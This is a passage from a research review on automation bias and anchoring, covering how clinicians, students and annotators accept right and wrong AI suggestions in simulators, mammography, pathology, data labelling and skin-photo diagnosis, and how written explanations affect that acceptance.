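Students who followed a wrong instruction might have skipped the gauges, or they might have looked at them and believed the monitor anyway. To try to separate these explanations, Skitka gave 200 other students three written scenarios, set in an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. In each one, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and the text stated how reliable each was. She scored choices from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so the students showed no sign of a general preference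 for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, most followed the more reliable source.

Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than seeing and dismissing them. The scenarios are indirect evidence for this, since the people reading them had no joystick to hold and didn't have to look for anything. When one source in the scenarios indicated action and the other indicated doing nothing, people leaned towards action. In the nuclear scenario, the average score was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. The simulator's monitor usually prompted students to act when the gauges implied that nothing was needed, so a preference for action, rather than for automation, could explain some of their errors of commission.

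In another simulator experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Skitka found no detectable benefit from adding a second crew member, telling students they must verify every directive, or showing the word "Verify" on the display. Telling students about both kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. That may be because people can check a wrong instruction but have no cue when the monitor is silent.

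### Complacency and trust

AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, describes automation complacency as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly. It concerns how someone watches a system, whereas automation bias concerns what they decide. A pilot who hasn't looked at the gauges for ten minutes is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. If a fault then develops and the computer misses it, she will probably miss it too, and her complacency will have led to an error of omission. Errors of commission can happen without a long period of monitoring. Someone who uses the reporting form only once can accept a wrong provision without checking it.

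The boundary between complacency and automation bias is less clear in practice, because researchers usually infer both from missed events. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review that the two overlap and that both depend on how people divide their attention. Skitka's conclusion about the gauges fits that view, since she attributes both kinds of error to a lack of vigilance.

People can follow a system that they don't trust much. The students in Skitka's study underrated the monitor but still followed most of its wrong instructions. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%.

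Students' errors were related to how much they trusted the monitor. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of commission (a correlation of −0.44). Those who agreed more that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more of these errors, and this correlation was stronger (0.66). However, students answered these questions after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

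### A suggested category in mammography

*Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions from a supposed AI. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
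|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the first column does not show how they perform on their own. Each row compares cases where the suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong. The fall of 60 points among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help they got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If they would have rated 60% of both sets correctly unaided, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated 40% correctly, the two figures are reversed. The experiment does not show which is closer to the truth.

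Inexperienced radiologists accepted 79.7% of the right suggestions and at most 80.2% of the wrong ones. The second figure is an upper limit because some of their errors may have been other wrong categories. At that limit, they followed right and wrong suggestions about equally often, as they would have done without looking at the images. Very experienced radiologists accepted 82.3% of the right suggestions and at most 54.5% of the wrong ones. Experience made a large difference to accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, but barely changed it when the suggestion was right.

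An eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez also reviews, examined errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The AI therefore made the same readers less likely to find these cancers, although the study was small and the researchers chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors.

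In the best evidence from routine screening, omission errors of this kind have not outweighed the benefits of AI support. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading. Cancers found between screenings, where missed cases would tend to appear, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

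### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

A radiologist can choose a different category about as easily as the suggested one, but in many other jobs, rejecting a suggestion creates extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra work makes people accept more errors. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the mistakes on those of real language models. Each participant saw ten tables and marked the suggested figure for each as correct or incorrect. Half also had to enter the right value whenever they chose "incorrect".

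People marked fewer figures as incorrect if they had to enter a value. This extra work made them more willing to accept any figure, right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. In a tool with fewer errors, the same shift would probably raise accuracy more, because there would be more correct figures to leave alone and fewer wrong ones to miss. The shift could still do more harm than good if missing an error is much worse than making an unnecessary correction.

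The effect may have little to do with AI. Beck and colleagues point out that survey researchers have repeatedly found that people give answers that spare them further questions. Participants would have had the same reason to click "correct" if a human clerk had extracted the figures.

Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Only 1,230 participants, fewer than half, had answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with less favourable views caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. They may have been more careful or better at reading tables to begin with, so the result doesn't show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate.

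Participants seem to have missed many of the errors because they lacked knowledge. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction about purchased electricity. The study had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how many people would have made these mistakes anyway. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), unlike the eye doctors and sleep technologists in the previous section.

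Beck and colleagues also varied the first three suggestions, so that some participants saw three correct figures and others three wrong ones. This made no difference to how they treated the remaining seven. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth made no difference either. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rewards combined with immediate feedback did help people reject wrong answers. The feedback may have helped more than the rewards, although the two studies used very different tasks and most of Beck's participants had little chance of winning the bonus.

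### The objection that bad advice is enough

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors given erroneous AI advice with doctors given error-free AI advice. In response, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that results described as automation bias show the effect of bad information. Bad advice from humans has the same effect, they argue, because anyone who takes a credible adviser seriously will do worse when the adviser is wrong.

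The objection also applies to the mammography figures, because they compare responses to right and wrong suggestions. Adding an unaided group answers only part of the objection. Skitka's simulator study and the eye-tracking study show that people can do worse with a faulty aid than with none, but a careless human assistant might have had the same effect.

| Comparison | What a difference would establish |
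|---|---|
| Wrong AI suggestions and right AI suggestions | People's decisions depend on the suggestion |
| Wrong AI suggestions and no suggestions | Wrong suggestions do harm |
| The same wrong suggestions, labelled as AI or as human | The machine label changes the harm |

How much the objection matters depends on what "automation bias" means. If the term just means over-reliance on automated advice, evidence that people also over-rely on colleagues does not count against it. If it means that people defer to machines because they are machines, only the last comparison tests it directly.

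A good test would give people identical advice, both right and wrong, and tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. If, for example, people accepted 60% of the wrong suggestions labelled as AI and 45% of the same suggestions labelled as human, the comparison with right suggestions would help explain the difference. Accepting more of those too under the AI label would mean that people give AI advice more weight in general, whereas accepting more of only the wrong ones would mean that the label makes them worse at spotting errors. Participants should also have reason to think both advisers are equally accurate, since it makes sense to follow the better one more often. Skitka's written scenarios came close to this by stating how reliable both sources were, and participants showed no preference for the computer, but the alternative was a set of gauges rather than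 a person.

### Human and machine labels

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) had physicians diagnose X-rays with accurate or inaccurate advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice reduced the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, according to Sánchez. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' post about the experiment, reports that physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice whatever its source. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but this didn't keep them from following it.

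This is good support for Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for doctors reading X-rays. Other research has found differences between the labels, but in both directions. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people moved their numerical estimates further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Beck and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot (2024), who found that exchanges with AI worsened people's biases more than exchanges with other humans did.

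Research has also found the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people distrust decisions by algorithms and prefer human ones. According to Beck and colleagues' summary, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people became more averse to algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans overall. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a medical reference service's summary of a journal article, reports that aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. The 75% figure does not measure how much aversion changed people's decisions.

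Aversion to algorithms and over-reliance on them can coexist. Someone can say that she would rather have a human adviser and still accept the answer on the screen, as did the radiologists who rated the AI's advice lower. People also need to learn about a mistake before it can make them averse to the algorithm. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm's errors, whereas people in over-reliance experiments often get no feedback. That may be why Beck's participants became no more cautious after three wrong figures in a row.

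Even if the label makes no difference, people may encounter human and machine advice differently. According to the post about the X-ray experiment, physicians usually review a case themselves before consulting a colleague, and then discuss it back and forth. An automated system that offers less discussion may lead them to look for confirmation instead. Today's chatbots can discuss a case at length, but many people don't ask them to.

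Beck and colleagues cite earlier work on data labelling in which people correcting automated suggestions made more systematic errors than people working alone, whose errors were fairly random. If several reviewers advised by the same AI system all accept the same wrong figure, they will agree with each other, and a project that judges quality by agreement between reviewers will count the error as reliable data.

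## Anchoring on a suggested category

A suggestion can pull people's answers towards it even when they have no reason to trust its source, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

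### Two accounts of the pull

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the number in front of them, move towards what they believe and stop too soon. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which looks for the same effect in language models that score other models' work, still gives this as the proposed mechanism. In another of the 1974 experiments, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from there, but not nearly far enough.

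Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed a rival account, selective recall, in the 1990s. In their account, a person deciding whether the share of African countries in the UN is above or below 65% briefly considers that it might be 65% and thinks of facts that would fit, such as all the African countries she can name. Those facts are still on her mind when she makes her estimate, so the anchor changes the evidence she uses.

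When the anchor is a number, both accounts predict estimates too close to it, so the accounts are hard to tell apart. Their predictions differ more when the anchor is a category. If the categories have an order, as on the BI-RADS scale for mammograms, insufficient adjustment predicts errors that fall between the suggested category and the right one. For example, a radiologist who starts from a suggested 5 when the right category is 3 may stop at 4. Provisions of criminal law have no such order, so a person who starts from section 111 can't stop partway to section 130.

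The nearest equivalent is checking the suggested category first. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes people who first decide whether the suggested label is correct and consider others only if it isn't. The user of the reporting form would check whether section 111 will do and, if it seems to, choose it, even though section 130 fits better. If she rejects section 111, the highlighting should not affect her choice among the remaining provisions.

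If anchoring works through selective recall, a suggested category should still influence a reviewer after she rejects it. When she considers whether section 111 fits, she notices the call to drive people out of town and pays less attention to the vilification. After rejecting section 111, she might choose another provision about threats, and her written reasons might focus on the call to action whichever provision she chooses.

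Research on image labelling gives some support to the checking account. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, modelled how people label ambiguous images when they see a proposed category:

probability of accepting = δ + (*u* − δ) × *p*

Here *p* is the share of people who would choose the category without a proposal, *u* is an upper limit close to 1 (set to 0.99), and δ measures how strongly the proposal pulls people towards the category. For one set of mouse bone images, δ was 0.36. The formula then implies that 36% of people accept a category that nobody would have chosen unaided, and 68% accept one that half would have chosen. The increase is largest for the least plausible proposals.

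In the model, people who reject a proposal choose among the other categories in the same proportions as people who never saw a proposal. The simulated choices closely resembled real ones, as the checking explanation predicts. But Schmarje and colleagues compared simulated and real choices in broad groups of more and less likely categories, which could hide a shift towards categories similar to the rejected one.

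### Anchoring without trust, and trust without anchoring

Suppose the reporting form tells users that it highlights a provision at random, and 40% of them choose section 111 when the form highlights it, compared with 25% when it doesn't. The highlight has then shifted their answers even though they had no reason to trust it. This is anchoring without automation bias, provided that choosing another provision takes no more effort. If it takes more, some users may choose the highlighted provision to save effort.

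Suppose a pathologist's software has been reliable for months. It reports that 60% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and she signs off on that figure without looking at the image. This is automation bias, but neither account of anchoring describes it, because she makes no adjustment and recalls no evidence.

People can also anchor on their own first judgement, which could lead them to rely too little on the AI. If the pathologist first estimates 40%, then sees the AI's 60% and moves only to 43%, she may be anchored on her own estimate. Some labelling projects, such as *WhoSaidIt* (2026), show the model's labels only after people have made their own judgement. This avoids anchoring on the model, but people can still anchor on that first judgement.

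In most experiments the AI is credible, so trust and anchoring can both shift people's judgments toward its suggestion. The size of the shift doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the standard measure of the shift is the weight of advice, which Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer introduced in 1997:

**weight of advice** = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

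If a pathologist first estimates 40%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

The ratio can fall outside that range, and it has no value when the advice equals the first estimate. Many researchers cut off values below 0 and above 1, which hides how far some people moved. Others divide the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. This normalised version always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether a person moved toward the advice or away from it.

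| Initial | Advice | Final | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 60 | 80 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | none | 0.5 |

In the second row, the pathologist moves away from the advice, yet the normalised version still indicates some reliance on it. In the last row, it gives 0.5 even though the advice matched what she already thought.

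Neither version works for unordered categories, because subtracting one from another means nothing. Suppose a user first chooses section 185, on insult, sees section 111 suggested, rejects it and ends with section 130, the right answer. Putting the section numbers into the formula gives (130 − 185)/(111 − 185), or 0.74, which would mean she had moved about three-quarters of the way to the suggestion.

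Researchers can instead use the switch fraction, the share of users who change their first choice to the suggested one. Of 100 users who first chose section 185, perhaps 50 keep it, 35 switch to the suggested section 111 and 15 move to section 130. The switch fraction is 35%. The 15 should be reported separately because they changed their minds without following the suggestion. Researchers can also score how far each final choice is from the right one. On the BI-RADS scale they can count steps, but for legal provisions someone must first decide which ones are close, as Sekwenz and colleagues did when they chose their wrong suggestions.

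A third method does not require a first answer. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people name objects in photographs and compared how often they chose a proposed category when it was on the screen and when it was not. Showing the proposal raised the category's share of answers by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, 7.0 for a collection of everyday scenes and 4.5 for animals. For two collections of street scenes, the share rose by 6.1 points in one and fell by 1.8 in the other. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the variation to how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the categories are. The proposals came from other human annotators, so people can be drawn towards a suggested category even when it does not come from an AI.

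### Estimating tumour cells with and without AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied anchoring and automation bias together in a routine pathology task, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Errors in this estimate can affect treatment, because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each made estimates for 20 images without AI. After a two-week break, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's prediction, markings on the cells it had detected and examples that explained its reasoning. The AI was a working model whose predictions were highly accurate on about half the images and much too high or too low on many of the others. In both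 rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

| Average error, in percentage points | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The experts were reliably more accurate with the AI. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. To count harmful switches, Rosbach and colleagues scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of this threshold as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts switched from their original side of the threshold to the AI's. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and overturned a correct first judgement in 38. Those 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all assisted estimates, within the range of 6% to 11% that a review had found in other medical fields.

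The 7% understates how often wrong advice leads an expert to abandon a correct judgement, because the 560 estimates include many where this couldn't happen, as the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

Experts therefore made more harmful switches than helpful ones, even though their average error fell. Both can happen because a switch is counted whenever an estimate crosses the line between categories, however much the error changes. If the truth is 40, an expert who moves from 60 to 45 removes 15 points of error without changing category. If the truth is 28, an expert who moves from 27 to 23 adds only four points of error but moves from the correct category to the wrong one.

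The normalised weight of advice averaged 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's prediction (0.44). In this model, the AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. The normalised weight of advice was also higher with the countdown, at 0.54 compared with 0.48, a statistically reliable difference. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without, but the average error in those cases was larger with it (27.8 points compared with 19.4), though with so few cases this comparison is only descriptive. Other research on time pressure is mixed. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a study of AI-assisted predictions of students' performance found stronger anchoring under time limits, while one on consumers' price judgements found no effect.

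Experts with more experience moved less towards the AI's suggestions, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI moved more. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when experts used the AI.

The experiment had no group that made a second estimate without AI. People who judge the same image two weeks apart rarely give exactly the same answer, and some of these changes will cross the 25% line to the AI's side by chance. Chance also inflates the measured pull. An expert who ignored the AI's prediction of 60 and happened to move from 40 to 45 would score 0.25 on the normalised measure. If the countdown made estimates more erratic, it could raise that score without making anyone rely more on the AI. The statistical model would probably also give the AI's prediction some weight even if every expert ignored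 it, because a good prediction and a fresh look at the image both tend to be close to the truth. The real pull is therefore probably smaller than these figures, but measuring the difference would require a control group.

### Whether moving towards good advice is a bias

Suppose the real pull were 0.5. That might still be no bias, because averaging two independent estimates usually improves on either. If the expert and the AI make independent errors and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight to give the advice is

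best weight = *E* ÷ (*E* + *A*)

where *E* is the expert's average squared error and *A* is the AI's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the expert's typical error is 15 points and the AI's is 10, it is 225/(225 + 100), or 0.69. An expert who gave that AI a weight of 0.3 would be relying on it too little.

A number spun on a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it is a bias. An AI's estimate can carry information, so moving towards it is a bias only when people move further than the AI's accuracy justifies.

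Rosbach and colleagues describe their result as moderate anchoring, but they cite research suggesting that it is rational to move around 50% of the way toward independent, well-meant advice, and report that people typically move only about 30%. Their AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234. Experts who gave the AI's estimate and their own roughly equal weight were therefore close to a sensible policy, if they couldn't tell good predictions from bad ones.

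Experts gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was more accurate than their own estimate and 0.30 when it was less accurate. Rosbach and colleagues take the 0.30 as a sign that experts could not fully disregard inaccurate advice. But the researchers sorted the cases using the true percentages, which the experts didn't have, so giving some weight to a prediction that turned out to be worse may have been reasonable at the time. The gap between the two weights suggests that experts could partly tell which predictions to follow, although a second look at the images would also have brought them closer to the accurate ones.

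Someone choosing a category can't average their own answer with the suggested one. The user of the reporting form can't put a weight of 0.69 on section 111; she either accepts it or doesn't. If she can't tell when the suggestion is wrong, her best policy is to follow either her own judgement or the suggestion, whichever is right more often, as with the 99% adviser. A pull towards the suggestion that would improve a numerical estimate by a few points can lead her to replace a right category with a wrong one.

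### Pre-filled labels

People who label data for research or for training AI often start from suggested labels, which they then accept or correct. In an early study of untrained annotators by Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), German students sorted tweets about Covid-19 measures into four categories. On a set of control tweets, students were 71% accurate without suggestions and 91% accurate with suggestions from a fixed model. However, the model had been trained on the same expert-labelled tweets that the controls were drawn from, so its suggestions matched the experts' labels 97% of the time. The result shows that students accept correct suggestions, but it is little evidence of how they treat wrong ones. Students accepted 73% of all the suggestions they saw in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become less critical over time.

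Language models can now suggest labels for almost any text without special training. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested such suggestions with 410 annotators. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's labels, either listed beneath the quote or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote in each condition.

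| | Unaided | With GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions saved no time, though some of the extra seconds went to rating the suggestions. Assisted annotators felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but their failure rate on questions that tested basic understanding did not change detectably.

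One comparison bears on whether the effect is anchoring or automation bias. Some annotators saw the heading "Suggested tags" and others saw "Suggested tags from AI", and the majority's overlap with GPT-4 was above 80% in both groups. Trust in AI specifically therefore seems to explain little of the effect, though annotators may still have trusted the unattributed tags because they appeared on an official-looking form.

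The suggestions could change a researcher's conclusions. Without them, majorities applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions listed beneath the quotes, majorities applied it to 19, and it tied for second place. Since these labels are matters of interpretation, the results don't show that the assisted labels were worse.

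*ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar convergence among people labelling social media comments about housing. The same people first labelled one set of comments unaided and then corrected a language model's labels on another. In the second round they agreed much more with each other, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar change between the two sets, so a difference in the comments is a less likely explanation. Practice may still have contributed to the increased agreement.

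A small pilot study with video suggests the opposite. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 annotators mark where events began and ended and label them as, for example, normal or abnormal. With AI suggestions, they worked 23% faster on average and were more consistent with one another, but their labels matched a human consensus about as well as before. The suggestions seem mainly to have standardised where people placed the event boundaries.

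Averages can also hide a few very compliant reviewers. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed existing error marks on machine translations, including some that the researchers had planted where there was no error. On average, raters removed most of the planted marks, but a minority often left them in place.

### When anchored labels become ground truth

Researchers often score a model against labels that people have checked, treating those labels as correct. If the same model suggested the labels, its score rises with every error that people accept. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of people who worked without suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.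 Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had reviewed its own suggestions.

An invented example shows how this could reverse a ranking. Model A labels 70 of 100 items correctly. Reviewers see its labels, keep the 70 correct ones and fix half of the 30 errors. The resulting "ground truth" still contains 15 of A's errors, so A appears to be 85% accurate. Model B, which nobody used for suggestions, is right on 80% of items of every kind. It matches 68 of the 85 correct labels. On the 15 items with wrong labels, B's 12 correct answers are counted as errors, and its other three answers match only if they repeat A's mistakes. B therefore scores between 68% and 71%, although it is more accurate than A.

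Beck and colleagues point out in their study of emissions figures that anchored labels are also used to train later models. An error that people accept can therefore become a later model's suggestion.

If some people label a sample without suggestions, researchers can estimate how much suggestions shift people's choices and partly correct for it. Schmarje and colleagues use their formula to estimate that if 68% of people accepted a proposed category in the mouse-bone images, about 50% would have chosen it unaided. Penquitt and colleagues applied this kind of correction to their photographs. It reduced the shift for kitchen objects from 16.8 points to 7.2, but in the street scenes where the proposal had added 6.1 points, it reduced the shift only to 5.5.

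## How explanations change the acceptance of wrong suggestions

Once a human reviewer has accepted a wrong label, later users of the data are unlikely to find the error. The best time to catch it is while the reviewer is still considering the suggestion, and designers often add an explanation to help reviewers do this.

### The argument for explanations

The usual argument has three premises:

1. An explanation reveals the reasoning behind the AI's suggestion.
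2. People can judge whether that reasoning is sound.
3. When a suggestion is wrong, the reasoning behind it is noticeably worse.

If all three hold, people who see explanations should reject more wrong suggestions without rejecting more right ones.

Explanations written by language models often don't reveal the reasoning behind a suggestion. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, trained one neural network to classify photographs of skin and had a different model, GPT-4V, explain the results. GPT-4V's text justified the network's classification but did not record how the network had reached it. The same problem can arise when one model produces both the suggestion and the explanation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describe a language model's rationales as plausible narratives that fit its output, not insights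 into its workings. Heat maps are based more directly on the model's behavior. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made theirs by blacking out one small square of an image at a time and measuring how much the model's score for its answer changed. Such a map shows which parts of the image affected the score, but not why they did.

An explanation can still help even if this premise is false. When an explanation mentions a mole's irregular border, a doctor can look at the border, regardless of how the explanation was produced.

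People have to read an explanation for it to affect their decisions, and sometimes they prefer not to. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants made lending decisions using an AI's predictions of who would default. Those who learned from an explanation that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, they undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate.

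Readers' ability to judge the reasoning depends on what they know. Three dermatologists graded the explanations in the skin experiment for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people still did about 12 percentage points better with GPT-4V's text than with a heat map. They seem to have responded to the text without noticing its low quality.

The third premise often fails too. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's text rarely mentioned signs that were absent from the photograph. In one case, the network mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the text described the two halves of the mole as not matching. Unusual moles can be asymmetrical, so the observation was plausible even though the diagnosis was wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers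 in particular, but a fluent, consistent explanation of a wrong answer gives them no such warning.

### Cheaper checking and persuasion

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), and Fok and Weld in their work on verifiability, argue that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make suggestions easier to check. Suppose an AI suggests which of two exits from a maze can be reached. If it only names the exit, people have to solve the maze to check the suggestion. If it also draws the route, they can see in a few seconds whether the line crosses a wall. In the earlier checking model, cutting a check from 60 seconds to five makes it worthwhile even when the AI is usually right.

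An explanation can also persuade people without helping them check the suggestion. Xu and colleagues suggest that a written explanation is more persuasive than an image because it offers a complete story, whereas readers have to interpret a heat map themselves. They add that once a text has mentioned an irregular border, people may see the border as irregular. This resembles the selective-recall account of anchoring, in which a suggestion changes the evidence people consider.

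Some explanations are easy to check but still persuade people of the wrong answer. On the reporting form, the rationale for section 111 quotes the post's call to drive people out of town, and the user can confirm the quotation in seconds. She may then feel that she has checked the answer, even though she still has to compare sections 111 and 130 to see which fits better.

The two mechanisms predict different changes in behaviour.

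| | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper checking** | People accept as many or more | People accept fewer |
| **Persuasion** | People accept more | People accept more |

Average accuracy can't distinguish them, because persuasion also raises it when the AI is usually right.

### Lay people judging skin photographs

Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma or a benign mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its confidence. Some people also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or GPT-4V's text. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when people saw the AI's help after first answering alone.

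| Form of help | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's article about the paper, Xu gives the gain and loss with written explanations as "about 13%" and "about 21%", both in percentage points. Weighting them by the ten right and two wrong suggestions gives the overall gain of 7.7 points.

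The forms of help that raised people's accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong, as would be expected if they persuaded people to accept the AI's answer in both cases. Compared with the verdict alone, written explanations raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people responded the same way whatever the AI's overall accuracy, adding written explanations would lower their average accuracy with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

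The loss of 21 points may be larger than the gain of 13 only because people had more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Overall, they were right on about 70% of the photographs when working alone. If that was true both of photographs with right suggestions and of those with wrong ones, right suggestions could improve at most 30 answers in 100, while wrong ones could spoil 70. With written explanations, accuracy rose by 44% of the possible gain and fell by 30% of the possible loss. With the verdict alone, the figures were 28% and 21%. Explanations raised both figures by about half, so people followed suggestions more often but were no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

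The extra harm from written explanations could be small. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimated it at 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the four forms of help. The researchers note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might have persuaded fewer people.

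### Physicians and medical students

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians received the same forms of help with a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph instead of choosing between two answers. The AI was right about 79% of the time. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whatever form of help they saw.

Overall, the AI raised the share of correct first diagnoses by more than 20 percentage points, from a baseline of 11.5%. Written explanations produced the smallest gain, 17.7 points, compared with about 26 when physicians saw only the AI's verdict, though this difference was not statistically reliable. DHInsights, a trade publication, reports the same 17.7-point gain for the published version. Written explanations helped physicians know when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49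 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI.

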